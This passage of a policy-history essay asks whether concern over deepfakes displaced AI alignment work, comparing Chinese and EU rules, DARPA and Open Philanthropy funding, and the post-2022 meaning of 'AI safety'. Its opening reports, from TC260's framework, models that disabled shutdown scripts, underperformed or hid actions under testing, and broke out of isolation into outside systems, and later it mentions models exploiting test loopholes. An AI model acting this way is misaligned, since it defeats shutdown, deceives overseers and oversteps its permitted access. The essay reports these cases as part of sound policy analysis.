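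TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) treats loss of control as something that has begun to happen. It cites reports of models that rewrote or disabled their shutdown script, and of others that deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done once they detected a test. Some models broke out of isolation and into the systems of real companies or organisations to improve their test scores. Nobody asked the models to do any of this, so it is misalignment in the full sense. TC260 also names poor alignment during training as a reason that safeguards fail.

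| Document | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis rules, 2022 | Binding | Fake and forbidden content, labels, consent, filings |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Content, training data, discrimination, accuracy, filings |
| Framework 1.0, 2024 | Guidance | Many risks, with loss of control as a future possibility |
| Framework 2.0, 2025 | Guidance | Adds preventing loss of control as a principle, with emergency stops |
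| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Joint guidelines from the CAC and other bodies | Detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour |
| Framework 3.0, 2026 | Guidance | Models that resist shutdown, deceive testers or break out of tests |

The binding rules in the table are about content, while the documents about loss of control are mostly advisory. Sheehan and Singer called control of politically sensitive content the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules and did not expect that to change. They also noted that regulators had finished some of the standards planned under the first framework and put them into effect within a year, giving labelling as their example.

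Enforcement has followed the same order. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes stricter enforcement in 2026 to the labelling requirements and new industry-specific rules. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the CAC punished apps including Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator, for labelling violations. ByteDance, the company behind Toutiao, owns both.

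The frameworks may have more effect than the word "guidance" suggests. The third does not legally mandate controls, although Mills says it does. But regulators can use it as a standard when they judge a company, as Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, explained in a television interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A Chinese company that needs the CAC to accept its filing has good reason to follow the CAC's advice. The registry requirement also started out light and quickly became heavy.

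In principle, regulators could use the registry against loss of control by refusing to accept a model until tests showed that it did not resist shutdown or deceive its testers. The scope of the 2023 measures is a harder problem, because they exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. That exemption makes sense for a law about content, because a forged video does not harm the public while it stays in the laboratory. It makes much less sense for the incidents in the third framework, in which models broke into outside systems during testing, because a model could do that long before its developer had to file anything.

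The exemption may not last. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reports from early November, describes plans for safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, along with new laws on data, computing power and algorithms. The reports included neither a draft text nor a date. The plan has support from the top, as Xi Jinping had said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". That may not be enough, since the national AI law that China's cabinet promised to start preparing in 2023 also had such support.

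### A clause in a European product law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law that sorted AI systems by how much harm they might do. It would ban a few uses, require testing and documentation for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and impose no new duties on most others. Deepfakes were in a small group between the high-risk systems and those with no new duties. Anyone who used AI to make a deepfake would have to disclose that it was artificial, with exceptions for police work, free expression and the arts.

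The draft was stricter about detecting deepfakes than about making them. It put police software for detecting them on the high-risk list, on the reasoning that a mistaken detector could help convict an innocent person. The member states took the detectors off the list in their version of December 2022. The Commission gave deepfakes only one paragraph in the draft, which was mainly about hiring, credit, policing and dangerous machinery.

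The 2021 draft contained no duties for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. Member states began discussing such systems that November, a year before ChatGPT's release. They mainly discussed who should be responsible when a small firm built, say, a hiring tool on a large company's model. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the developers of these models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties that autumn and preferred codes of conduct. In December the negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

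| | Deepfake disclosure | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| First proposed | April 2021 | 2023 |
| Who must act | Organisations and professionals that publish deepfakes; makers of generators | Developers of the largest models |
| What they must do | Disclose the fake; mark output so that software can recognise it | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
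| Main enforcer | National authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
| In force from | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2025 |

The two sets of duties have different origins, targets and enforcers, as expected under the separate-tracks view. If anything, attention to general-purpose models influenced the deepfake rules. The 2021 draft put the deepfake duty only on the person who used the system. The final Act also requires the developers of generators to mark their output. Negotiators added this duty after ChatGPT and the new image generators had drawn attention to developers.

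The Act also addresses alignment more directly than China's binding rules do. Its preamble's list of systemic risks includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply names loss of control as one of four risks they must always assess. The code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, so a developer that does not sign the code has to show that it meets them in some other way.

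By the middle of 2025, Europe had binding systemic-risk duties relevant to misalignment but was still a year away from applying its deepfake clause. This order is very hard to reconcile with the displacement view. The deepfake clause had been in the draft for two years before anyone proposed the systemic-risk duties, yet it did not keep them out, and they took effect first.

### The ban on "nudification" apps and the delay for high-risk systems

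In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment banned AI apps that "nudify" people in photographs and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban had begun to apply on December 2, 2026. The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were originally due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now begin on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

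The order of events is evidence against a trade between the delay and the ban on nudification. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. Companies had also been lobbying for more time. The proposal contained no ban on nudification, so the delay did not depend on one at that stage. Around the new year, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. The Parliament and the member states added the ban during the negotiations that followed.

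The Commission's proposal would also have relaxed one of the rules on synthetic media by giving makers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to start marking their output. This makes it unlikely that the Commission was giving up other rules to get tougher on deepfakes.

Some members of the Parliament may still have made a subtler trade, voting for the package despite disliking the delay because it contained a ban they could be proud of, much as Governor Newsom could point to his deepfake bills when he vetoed SB 1047. A researcher could test this by checking whether members who had opposed the delay in committee changed their minds after the ban was added, and what reasons they gave. The negotiators' successive drafts would show whether either side had offered the ban in exchange for something.

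Even if there was a trade, the EU did not give up alignment. The postponed duties apply to systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and to AI inside products such as medical devices. They include accuracy tests and human oversight, which would catch some misaligned systems in ordinary use. But the duties on models with systemic risk, which cover loss of control, had been in force for almost a year and stayed in force.

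The ban mainly shows how slowly lawmakers dealt with the sexual use of deepfakes. The DeepNude app made news in June 2019, which gave Europe an early warning while the AI Act was still in progress. A 2024 directive told member states to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027, but the apps themselves remained legal under the AI Act for more than two years after it passed. The EU banned them only after a new scandal.

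### The same alarm in different institutions

China, Europe and the United States reacted to much the same fakes, and Chinese journalists were often reading American articles about them. But the responses were very different, and each resembled what the institutions involved already did. China gave the problem to a regulator that mainly controlled online content and could issue binding rules without waiting for the legislature. China also had a long habit of requiring registration, from published books to the colours of cars. The European Union was drafting a product-safety law, so it listed deepfakes as one item in its classification of risks. Congress used defense bills to order studies of deepfakes, and American states gave victims the right to sue.

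This explanation accounts better for the form of the rules than for when governments took up loss of control. European negotiators wrote loss of control into the AI Act in late 2023 and early 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and TC260 described the risk in September 2024. These governments had done very different things about deepfakes, yet they reached the subject within about a year of one another, probably because they had all seen what ChatGPT and its successors could do. If early work on deepfakes had strongly delayed or hastened attention to alignment, China, which did the most of that work, should have taken up the subject noticeably later or earlier than the others.

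Comparing China, Europe and the United States can't isolate the effect of institutions, because the three also differ in other ways, including their courts, their AI companies and how freely people can object to a law. A comparison within China is more informative. An expert committee connected to its science ministry published principles in June 2019 that called for "secure/safe and controllable" AI. In September 2021 the committee added that people should keep control over AI systems. Neither document was binding. Meanwhile, the CAC was turning its concerns about recommendation algorithms and deepfakes into law, and Sheehan credits the CAC with getting both onto the Central Committee's list.

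This suggests a version of the displacement view that has little to do with attention. Deepfakes helped the CAC, a content regulator, become the lead agency for AI, and the binding rules it wrote were about content. The principle of human control stayed with the science ministry, which mostly promoted research. But that ministry might never have issued binding rules for developers, and the CAC later supervised the frameworks on loss of control. The planned standards for the whole life of an AI system will be a fairer test. If the CAC writes them and they apply to models inside the laboratory, its history with deepfakes will not have confined it to content.

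## Funding for deepfake detection and for alignment research

From 2016 to 2021, deepfake detection and alignment research mostly had different funders, so they rarely competed for the same money. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the largest detection programmes, while alignment research relied on a few rich donors and on AI companies.

### A detection programme older than the word "deepfake"

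David Doermann's Media Forensics programme at DARPA was under way well before the alarm over deepfakes. Its call for proposals, *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), went out on September 29, 2015, two years before the Reddit forum for face-swaps opened. Military analysts were then checking images by hand and could not keep up. Doermann told the House Intelligence Committee in 2019 that he had lost sleep worrying that an adversary might someday fake an entire event, with pictures from several angles, video seemingly from different devices, and text to match.

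According to the Congressional Research Service, MediFor's researchers checked whether an image's pixels were consistent with each other, and whether the image was consistent with the laws of physics and with other sources of information. A shadow might fall the wrong way, for example, or the weather in a photograph might not match the records for that day. GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media* explains that software then combined the results of many of these tests into one "integrity score", so that analysts could start with the most suspicious items.

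The planned rise in MediFor's budget after 2017 was not a response to deepfakes. In May 2017, about half a year before the Reddit forum existed, DARPA reported spending $17.0 million on the programme in fiscal 2016, planned $22.5 million for 2017, and requested $28.9 million for 2018. (A federal fiscal year starts the previous October.) DARPA's next request, published in February 2018, two months after Samantha Cole's first article, gave the same 2018 figure to the nearest thousand dollars, though 2017 spending had been lower than planned, at $19.1 million.

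The new plan for 2018, however, added media made with "generative adversarial techniques" to what MediFor was meant to detect. Advances in fakery seem to have changed what the researchers studied before they affected the program's funding. DARPA also asked for less in 2019, $23.0 million, because the program was moving from development to testing. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reported that MediFor received $17.5 million that year and $5.3 million in 2020.

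The successor programme is more likely to have been funded because of deepfakes. DARPA's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2019), also a call for proposals, appeared on August 23, 2019, ten weeks after the House hearing. SemaFor covered text and audio as well as pictures, and looked for errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings on a generated face. According to DARPA's *SemaFor* page, this approach is attractive because a forger has to get every such detail right, while a defender needs to find only one mistake. SemaFor also aimed to determine who had made a fake and whether they had done so maliciously.

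Without the alarm, DARPA might have dropped the subject when MediFor ended. The hearing itself probably came too late to matter, since an agency needs months to design a programme of this size. SemaFor did not bring DARPA's detection spending back to the level planned for 2018. It received $9.7 million in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, and $19.7 million in 2021, about $2 million more than planned. The Congressional Research Service (2021) reported that DARPA then requested $23.4 million for 2022. The 2023 appropriation was about $22 million, and the request for 2024 was $18 million.

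### What else DARPA could have paid for

If detection took money from other research at DARPA, it most likely took it from programmes in the same part of the budget rather than from alignment research. In 2018 MediFor was the largest of eight programmes in a project called Information Analytics Technology, with 19 percent of the project's $150.2 million. None of the other seven was about alignment. They included tools to help commanders plan missions, software for tracing networks that traffic in weapons of mass terror, and a programme to monitor soldiers' health through their smartphones.

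DARPA's main AI project was in a different part of the budget and was growing fast. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows $69.2 million for 2018, $96.9 million for 2019 and a request for $161.2 million for 2020. Congress had added $25 million for AI research in 2019 on its own initiative. The project aimed to turn machines into "trusted partners" for soldiers, mostly by making them more capable. It is unclear how much of the money went to assurance, meaning evidence that a system will behave as its developers intend. DARPA had an assurance programme, Assured Autonomy, which began in 2017 and looked for ways to guarantee the safety of systems that keep learning.

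Detection was also a tiny part of the Pentagon's AI spending. The Cipher Brief's *Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI* put its unclassified AI investment at a proposed $2.5 billion for fiscal 2021, up from $600 million five years earlier. SemaFor's $19.7 million was less than 1 percent of the 2021 figure. An official who wanted to fund alignment could have drawn on many larger budgets.

By one estimate, the whole alignment field spent about $9 million in 2017, and MediFor's budget for that year would have tripled it. A supporter of the displacement view could therefore reply that small sums mattered enormously to alignment. But DARPA had committed itself to media forensics by 2015, for military reasons. The funding gap reflects how little the government cared about alignment, and it would have been much the same without deepfakes.

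### The two sums, year by year

Besides DARPA, Facebook was the best-known funder of deepfake detection. In September 2019 it announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge, with Microsoft and several universities as partners, and pledged more than $10 million. The money was for research, a large set of videos made with paid actors, and $1 million in prizes. More than 2,000 people entered. In June 2020 the organisers announced that the winning program had correctly classified about 65 percent of the videos in a test set that entrants had not been able to see.

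The largest funder of alignment was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, so in one sense money for both fields came from Facebook. But Facebook's managers chose to fund the challenge and Open Philanthropy's staff chose the alignment grants, and neither group had to give up anything for the other's project.

Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to work on AI risk by October 2016, including $5.5 million to help launch a centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. For later years the most useful source is McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025. It covers research on risks from advanced AI and excludes work on disinformation,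 so comparing its figures with funding for deepfake detection should not count the same money twice.

| Year | Detection | Source | Alignment and related work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $17.0 million | DARPA | $7.5 million, all Open Philanthropy grants up to October | Lifeboat Foundation |
| 2017 | $19.1 million | DARPA | About $9 million | McAleese, from the Centre for Effective Altruism |
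| 2018 | $28.9 million, planned | DARPA | No comparable estimate | None |
| 2019 | $17.5 million, plus over $10 million pledged for the challenge | Congressional Research Service and Facebook's announcement | About $40 million | McAleese, from 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | $15.0 million for the two DARPA programmes | Congressional Research Service and a later version of its brief | $10 million to $50 million | McAleese, from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* |
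| 2021 | $19.7 million | Congressional Research Service | At least $30.6 million in three gifts, one of them spread over five years | McAleese |

The table has no column for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded detection research but lists each award separately. Nobody seems to have totaled the awards, and the IOGAN Act did not specify an amount for them.

In 2017 DARPA spent $2.12 on deepfake detection for every dollar spent on alignment research. In 2019 DARPA and Facebook together committed about $27.5 million to detection, or 69 cents for every dollar that went to alignment (44 cents without Facebook). Alignment funding therefore seems to have overtaken detection funding during the years when alarm about deepfakes was greatest.

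That ratio is rough. DARPA's fiscal year 2019 ended in September, when Facebook made a pledge that would take until well into 2020 to spend. The 2017 and 2019 estimates come from different organisations, so part of the increase from $9 million to $40 million may be due to a change of method. The ratio also excludes any classified detection work.

The biggest gap in the data is spending inside companies. Facebook, Google and Microsoft had staff working on manipulated media, and OpenAI and DeepMind had safety teams. McAleese estimated what companies contribute to AI safety by multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary and doubling the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. For four companies this came to $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. But those figures describe a later period, and two of the four companies, Anthropic and Conjecture,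 did not exist in 2019. Another $12.5 million would have brought detection funding up to the level of alignment funding in 2019, and a single large platform could have spent that much without disclosing it.

The comparison therefore can't establish which field was bigger. It better supports the claim that alignment funding did not shrink while detection was in the news. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants, found that the foundation's yearly total rose by an average of $9.3 million from 2015 to 2021, after adjusting for inflation. The totals vary widely because the foundation often pays for several years at once, and the trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.11). One smaller programme did shrink, but not until 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists about $2.3 million for each of the 2019 and 2020 classes, $1.0 million for 2021 and $1.84 million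 for 2022.

DARPA's funding for detection peaked in a budget drawn up before the alarm about deepfakes, and alignment funding grew at a foundation that was not funding detection on any comparable scale. This does not fit the displacement view, on which detection would have grown at the expense of alignment at the same funders. Alignment funding might still have grown faster without deepfakes, but these budgets give no particular reason to think so.

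### Where the money did overlap

Some institutions received both kinds of funding. DARPA (2021) chose the University of California, Berkeley to lead one of SemaFor's research teams, along with Purdue University, the software company Kitware and the research institute SRI International. Russell's centre, also at Berkeley, received another $11 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021. Each group had its own sponsor, so they were not competing for the same budget. SRI's contract alone was worth $11 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *SRI to develop new algorithms to help detect and defeat false information*), more than the estimated funding for all alignment work in 2017.

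Open Philanthropy itself came closer to funding both subjects. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists grants to CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Arnold and Toner's brief on AI accidents and, in 2020, a report on the threat from deepfakes. A researcher there could in principle have worked on misalignment instead of deepfakes. But CSET studied security and technology in general, and the deepfake report was one of its many publications.

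The NSF had a legal duty to support detection research and later ran a programme on AI safety. It planned to spend $10 million on that programme in each of 2023 and 2024, with Open Philanthropy supplying $5 million of the total. The NSF asked for ways to monitor systems for "unknown unknowns" and to inspect the internal logic of trained models, which is much closer to alignment than to image forensics. The simpler explanation for the programme's late start is that by 2023 a private donor was willing to share the cost and ChatGPT had made the subject respectable, though the delay could also be taken as evidence that detection had been holding back alignment at the NSF.

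### People and programmes that moved

Matt Turek's career comes closest to what the preparation view predicts. He took over MediFor after Doermann left, then ran SemaFor, and became acting deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office. According to The Cipher Brief's *DARPA's Focus on Manipulated Media Lays Out Technology for Combatting Disinformation*, that office oversees most of DARPA's computer science research on AI, including AI Forward, an initiative that sought more secure AI systems for national security.

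In March 2022 DARPA announced In the Moment, a programme managed by Turek, who had spent years working on fake media. Its aim was to measure how closely a computer's decisions match those of trusted people when experts disagree about the right answer, starting with the triage of wounded soldiers and civilians. This is alignment research, though of a narrow kind. Turek had also managed DARPA's programme on explainable AI, which studied why systems reach the decisions they do. That work is closer to alignment than deepfake detection is, so his experience with deepfakes may have added little beyond practice at running large programmes.

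Doermann went on to direct an AI institute at the University at Buffalo, and nothing suggests that he took up alignment there. The SemaFor programme moved in 2025, when DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) announced an agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, which has a background in product safety testing. Although the institute has "safety" in its name, the agreement is for more work on detecting synthetic media and tracing its origins.

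There is even less sign that money moved from alignment research to deepfake detection. Jack Clark asked Congress in 2019 to consider more money for detection, but he did not offer to give up OpenAI's own funding. No funder seems to have said publicly that it turned down an alignment proposal because of spending on deepfakes, or a detection proposal because of spending on alignment.

Two fields can compete for people as well as money. A graduate student who was good at machine learning in 2019 could have chosen either subject, and detection offered ready-made datasets, prizes and an obvious public purpose. Most of the challenge's 2,000 entrants were probably looking for an interesting problem in their spare time, and would have entered another competition if this one had not existed. A few might have become alignment researchers, but it would be impossible to tell that from grant totals.

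### The separate shocks since 2021

Since 2021 each field has had a serious funding crisis, and neither crisis had much to do with the other field. Alignment's came first. The FTX Future Fund, which depended on a cryptocurrency exchange, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November and the fund closed. Some of the field's earlier funding had also come from cryptocurrency, including an anonymous gift of $15.6 million to MIRI in 2021. That gift and a further $4 million from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin together came within about $100,000 of SemaFor's budget for the year. A field funded this way is far more exposed to cryptocurrency prices than to hearings about deepfakes.

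Funding for deepfake detection ran into political trouble in April 2025, when the NSF began to cancel grants for research on misinformation and disinformation, including some for detecting deepfakes. The NSF said it was concerned that such research could be used to restrict Americans' speech. Members of Congress had first become interested in detection as a defence against disinformation, which had helped justify funding it. That connection became a liability under an administration that regarded the study of disinformation as a cover for censorship. The Pentagon's work on detection survived, at least in part. DARPA had announced its agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute in March.

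Alignment funding has recovered since FTX collapsed. McAleese estimates that Open Philanthropy and two smaller funds gave about $80 million to AI safety in 2023. The total for 2024 is almost the same, according to estimates in the discussion attached to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, with $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. These totals count a little money twice, because Open Philanthropy also funds the Long-Term Future Fund. They exclude spending by universities, governments and companies. Companies probably now spend more than all the donors combined, but they do not publish comparable figures.

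Figures for 2025 are less certain. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) compiles grants from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. It shows more money going to AI than in the previous five years or so. A reader pointed out that the public database of Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, might be missing up to half of the foundation's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes the foundation as still the biggest funder in the field by far.

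The definition of alignment research can matter more than any of these events. McAleese's estimate of what universities contribute each year without support from the main donors ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much loosely related work it included. People could therefore use the low figure to argue that deepfakes had deprived alignment research of funding, or the high figure to argue against it.

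### The records that would settle it

DARPA's programme managers propose new programmes to their office directors, who can accept only some of them. The Information Innovation Office's records from 2018 and 2019 should show which other proposals it was considering when it approved SemaFor. It would be direct evidence of displacement if the next in line was a programme on AI assurance, but not if it was another way to monitor soldiers' smartphones. The NSF keeps reviews of the proposals it declines, and a historian with access could look for alignment proposals from 2019 to 2022 that reviewers liked but the agency said it could not afford. Open Philanthropy's notes on rejected applications would show whether its staff ever thought that work on fake media deserved the money more, or that the government was already taking care of AI risk.

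Public records would be enough to test the view that forensics funding prepared researchers for AI safety work. A researcher could list everyone who published work funded by MediFor or SemaFor, and match them with computer-vision researchers of similar age and standing who had no such funding. If the forensics group later published noticeably more on AI safety, the programmes probably trained people for it. If both groups moved into AI safety at the same rate after 2022, ChatGPT would be the more likely cause.

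## How the meaning of "AI safety" changed after 2022

In 2018, "AI safety" usually meant research on unintended harm from AI systems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper on which the White House based its 2016 list, was about accidents. In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues treated malicious use as a separate subject. At an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that also covered deliberate misuse.

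If deepfakes broadened the meaning of "AI safety", they did so slowly. Congress held its first hearing on deepfakes in 2019, but in 2021 Arnold and Toner were still writing about AI safety as the prevention of accidents. The term widened in 2023, after ChatGPT brought legislators, security officials and the public into the discussion. Some of these newcomers already used "safety" in a different sense. Social media companies have long had "trust and safety" teams, which deal with abuse, fraud and other harmful posts, and the phrase also appears in the commitments AI companies made in July 2023.

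### A cloned voice in the Senate

On May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by playing a statement in what sounded like his voice. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, software trained on his floor speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal then asked the audience to imagine the same voice endorsing Ukraine's surrender.

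Reporters liked the demonstration. Fox Business' *Senator kicks off AI hearing with deepfaked opening statement* led with it, and Virtualization Review (2023) described the hearing as an effort to tackle misuse such as deepfakes. The senators' questions covered much more, including jobs, copyright, local newspapers, privacy and children. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, was most interested in elections and in whether people could sue AI companies, judging by the headline of his press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023).

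Extinction came up early, but talk of unemployment displaced it for at least a few minutes. Blumenthal quoted a line by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman, the witness best placed to keep the discussion on loss of control, answered the question about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, then pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would cause significant harm to the world, but did not say how.

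John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, raised the subject again when he asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI field might kill everyone, intentionally or not, and to name specific rules. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits, and tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which capabilities should make a model subject to such a law. Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked about "constitutional AI", an alignment method in which developers train a model to follow written principles.

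Altman said he wanted licences for the much more powerful systems that might be built on the way to artificial general intelligence, and did not offer deepfakes as a reason. When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii mentioned a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest, he said that companies should label generated images. She replied that labels would not need a licensing scheme, and he agreed. Marcus called for funding for "AI safety research", then said that the term had "a lot of complications" in his field because it covered both short-term and long-term safety, and that he wanted money for both.

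Blumenthal's cloned voice may have helped the long-term side a little. He wanted attention for AI in general and had found that a deepfake was a good way to get it. *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, records that he recalled the clone when he opened the next hearing in July. His three witnesses that day, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all took loss of control seriously.

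### The promises and orders of 2023

On July 21, 2023, seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sorts them under three headings and places fake content under "trust" rather than "safety". The first commitment, under "safety", is to have experts attack new models to find dangers, including help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, help with hacking, control of physical equipment, and a model's capacity to copy itself. The fifth, under "trust", is to mark AI-generated sound and pictures, but it doesn't cover text. Promises about bias and privacy are in the same group.

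All the commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available. Some called for outside oversight but, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out, did not specify who would do the auditing.

President Biden's executive order of October 30, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), treated fake content as a safety issue. Section 4, on "safety and security", has eight parts, and the one on synthetic content follows the one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The order gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to authenticate, label and detect such content and to stop AI from producing sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The department then had another 180 days to write guidance.

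Loss of control got far fewer words in the order, but those words had more legal force. Biden defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security in ways such as these:

- making it much easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

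Companies developing such models had to give the government the results of their safety tests, including any on self-replication. Biden imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The part on synthetic content required work only from federal agencies, and the ability to fake a person's voice would not by itself have counted as one of the three dangers.

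The order also drew more on Congress's general AI provisions than on its deepfake provisions. It used the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and built on the risk framework that NIST had written under that act. The part on synthetic content cites none of the deepfake laws of 2019 and 2020.

Two days later, governments met at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) first mentions deceptive content in a paragraph on AI in daily life, along with fairness, privacy and bias. The next paragraph, on the most capable models, names two sources of substantial risk, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse.

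The phrase about alignment reappears word for word in the preamble of the EU's AI Act, whose negotiators reached agreement a month after the summit. Alignment thus entered binding law through a text that also covered misuse. Broadening the meaning of "safety" did not necessarily displace alignment. Governments that might have ignored a meeting on alignment alone, including China's, were willing to discuss it alongside hacking and pathogens.

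### Pages on fakes and pages on control

The Bletchley governments also commissioned a scientific review of AI risks, led by Bengio. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), published in May, covers malicious use first, then malfunctions, then broader social effects, an order that later editions kept. The section on malicious use begins with fake content that harms individuals, while loss of control comes under malfunctions.

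*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) are long enough for a rough comparison of how much space they give to different topics.

| Text | Fake content | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing, May 2023 | The opening demonstration, then questions about elections and labels | Gives way to jobs, then returns in Altman's proposed tests |
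| Company commitments, July 2023 | Fifth of eight, under "trust" | In the first, as a test for self-replication |
| Executive order, October 2023 | A part of its own, with work for agencies only | One of three dangers in the definition behind compulsory reporting |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Among the risks of daily life; disinformation again after cyber and biotechnology | Beside misuse, as one of two sources of substantial risk |
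| Report of January 2025 | First risk, about 5 pages | Seventh risk, about 10 pages |
| Report of February 2026 | First risk, about 5 pages | Sixth risk, about 8 pages |

Fake content comes before loss of control in the order of topics, but loss of control gets twice as many pages in the 2025 edition. Each edition also has a separate chapter on manipulating opinion. If those pages are counted with fake content, the two subjects get about ten pages each in 2025, while in 2026 fake content gets about twelve and loss of control about eight. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons together take up more space than either subject, with about 16 pages in 2025 and 14 in 2026.

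Fakes may come first because the evidence about them is better. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence of harm from AI-generated media as robust, while the evidence for risks from future systems comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also limited the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. They left bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to others, including a United Nations scientific panel whose preliminary report came out on July 1, 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The edition still covers fake content, although anyone can now make a convincing fake with tools well behind the frontier, which might show how firmly the subject was established by then.

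The second edition also treats loss of control as less speculative. Bengio called such scenarios hypothetical in 2025, but the summary a year later no longer uses the word. It still says that current systems lack the necessary capabilities, but adds that models had more often learned to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

### Biological and cyber misuse

In 2023, the forms of misuse that governments prioritized were mostly biological attacks and hacking. Both the companies' first commitment and Biden's definition of a dangerous model begin with weapons and hacking. Without deepfakes, officials would still have had reasons to add misuse to "AI safety", and the people who briefed them would have had other examples.

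Concern about fake content mostly led to labels, detectors and guidance, while concern about biological risk changed what companies did before releasing a model. Bengio reports that one major developer had raised its best model's biological risk rating from "low" to "medium". During 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, according to Bengio and colleagues, their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Criminals and state-backed groups were also already using general-purpose AI in their cyber operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

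Legislators hardly needed deepfakes to teach them to look for a bad actor. Laws against computer crime and germ warfare predate the first face-swap by decades, and large agencies are devoted to both. Someone who holds the displacement view might still argue that deepfakes made legislators more receptive to warnings about terrorists and hackers, which is possible. But those warnings came partly from people who also worried about alignment. Altman raised both biological agents and self-replication at the same hearing, and Amodei had helped write about malicious use in 2018. A company that has to test a model anyway would naturally look for both misuse and alignment failures.

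### Why the institutes began with synthetic content

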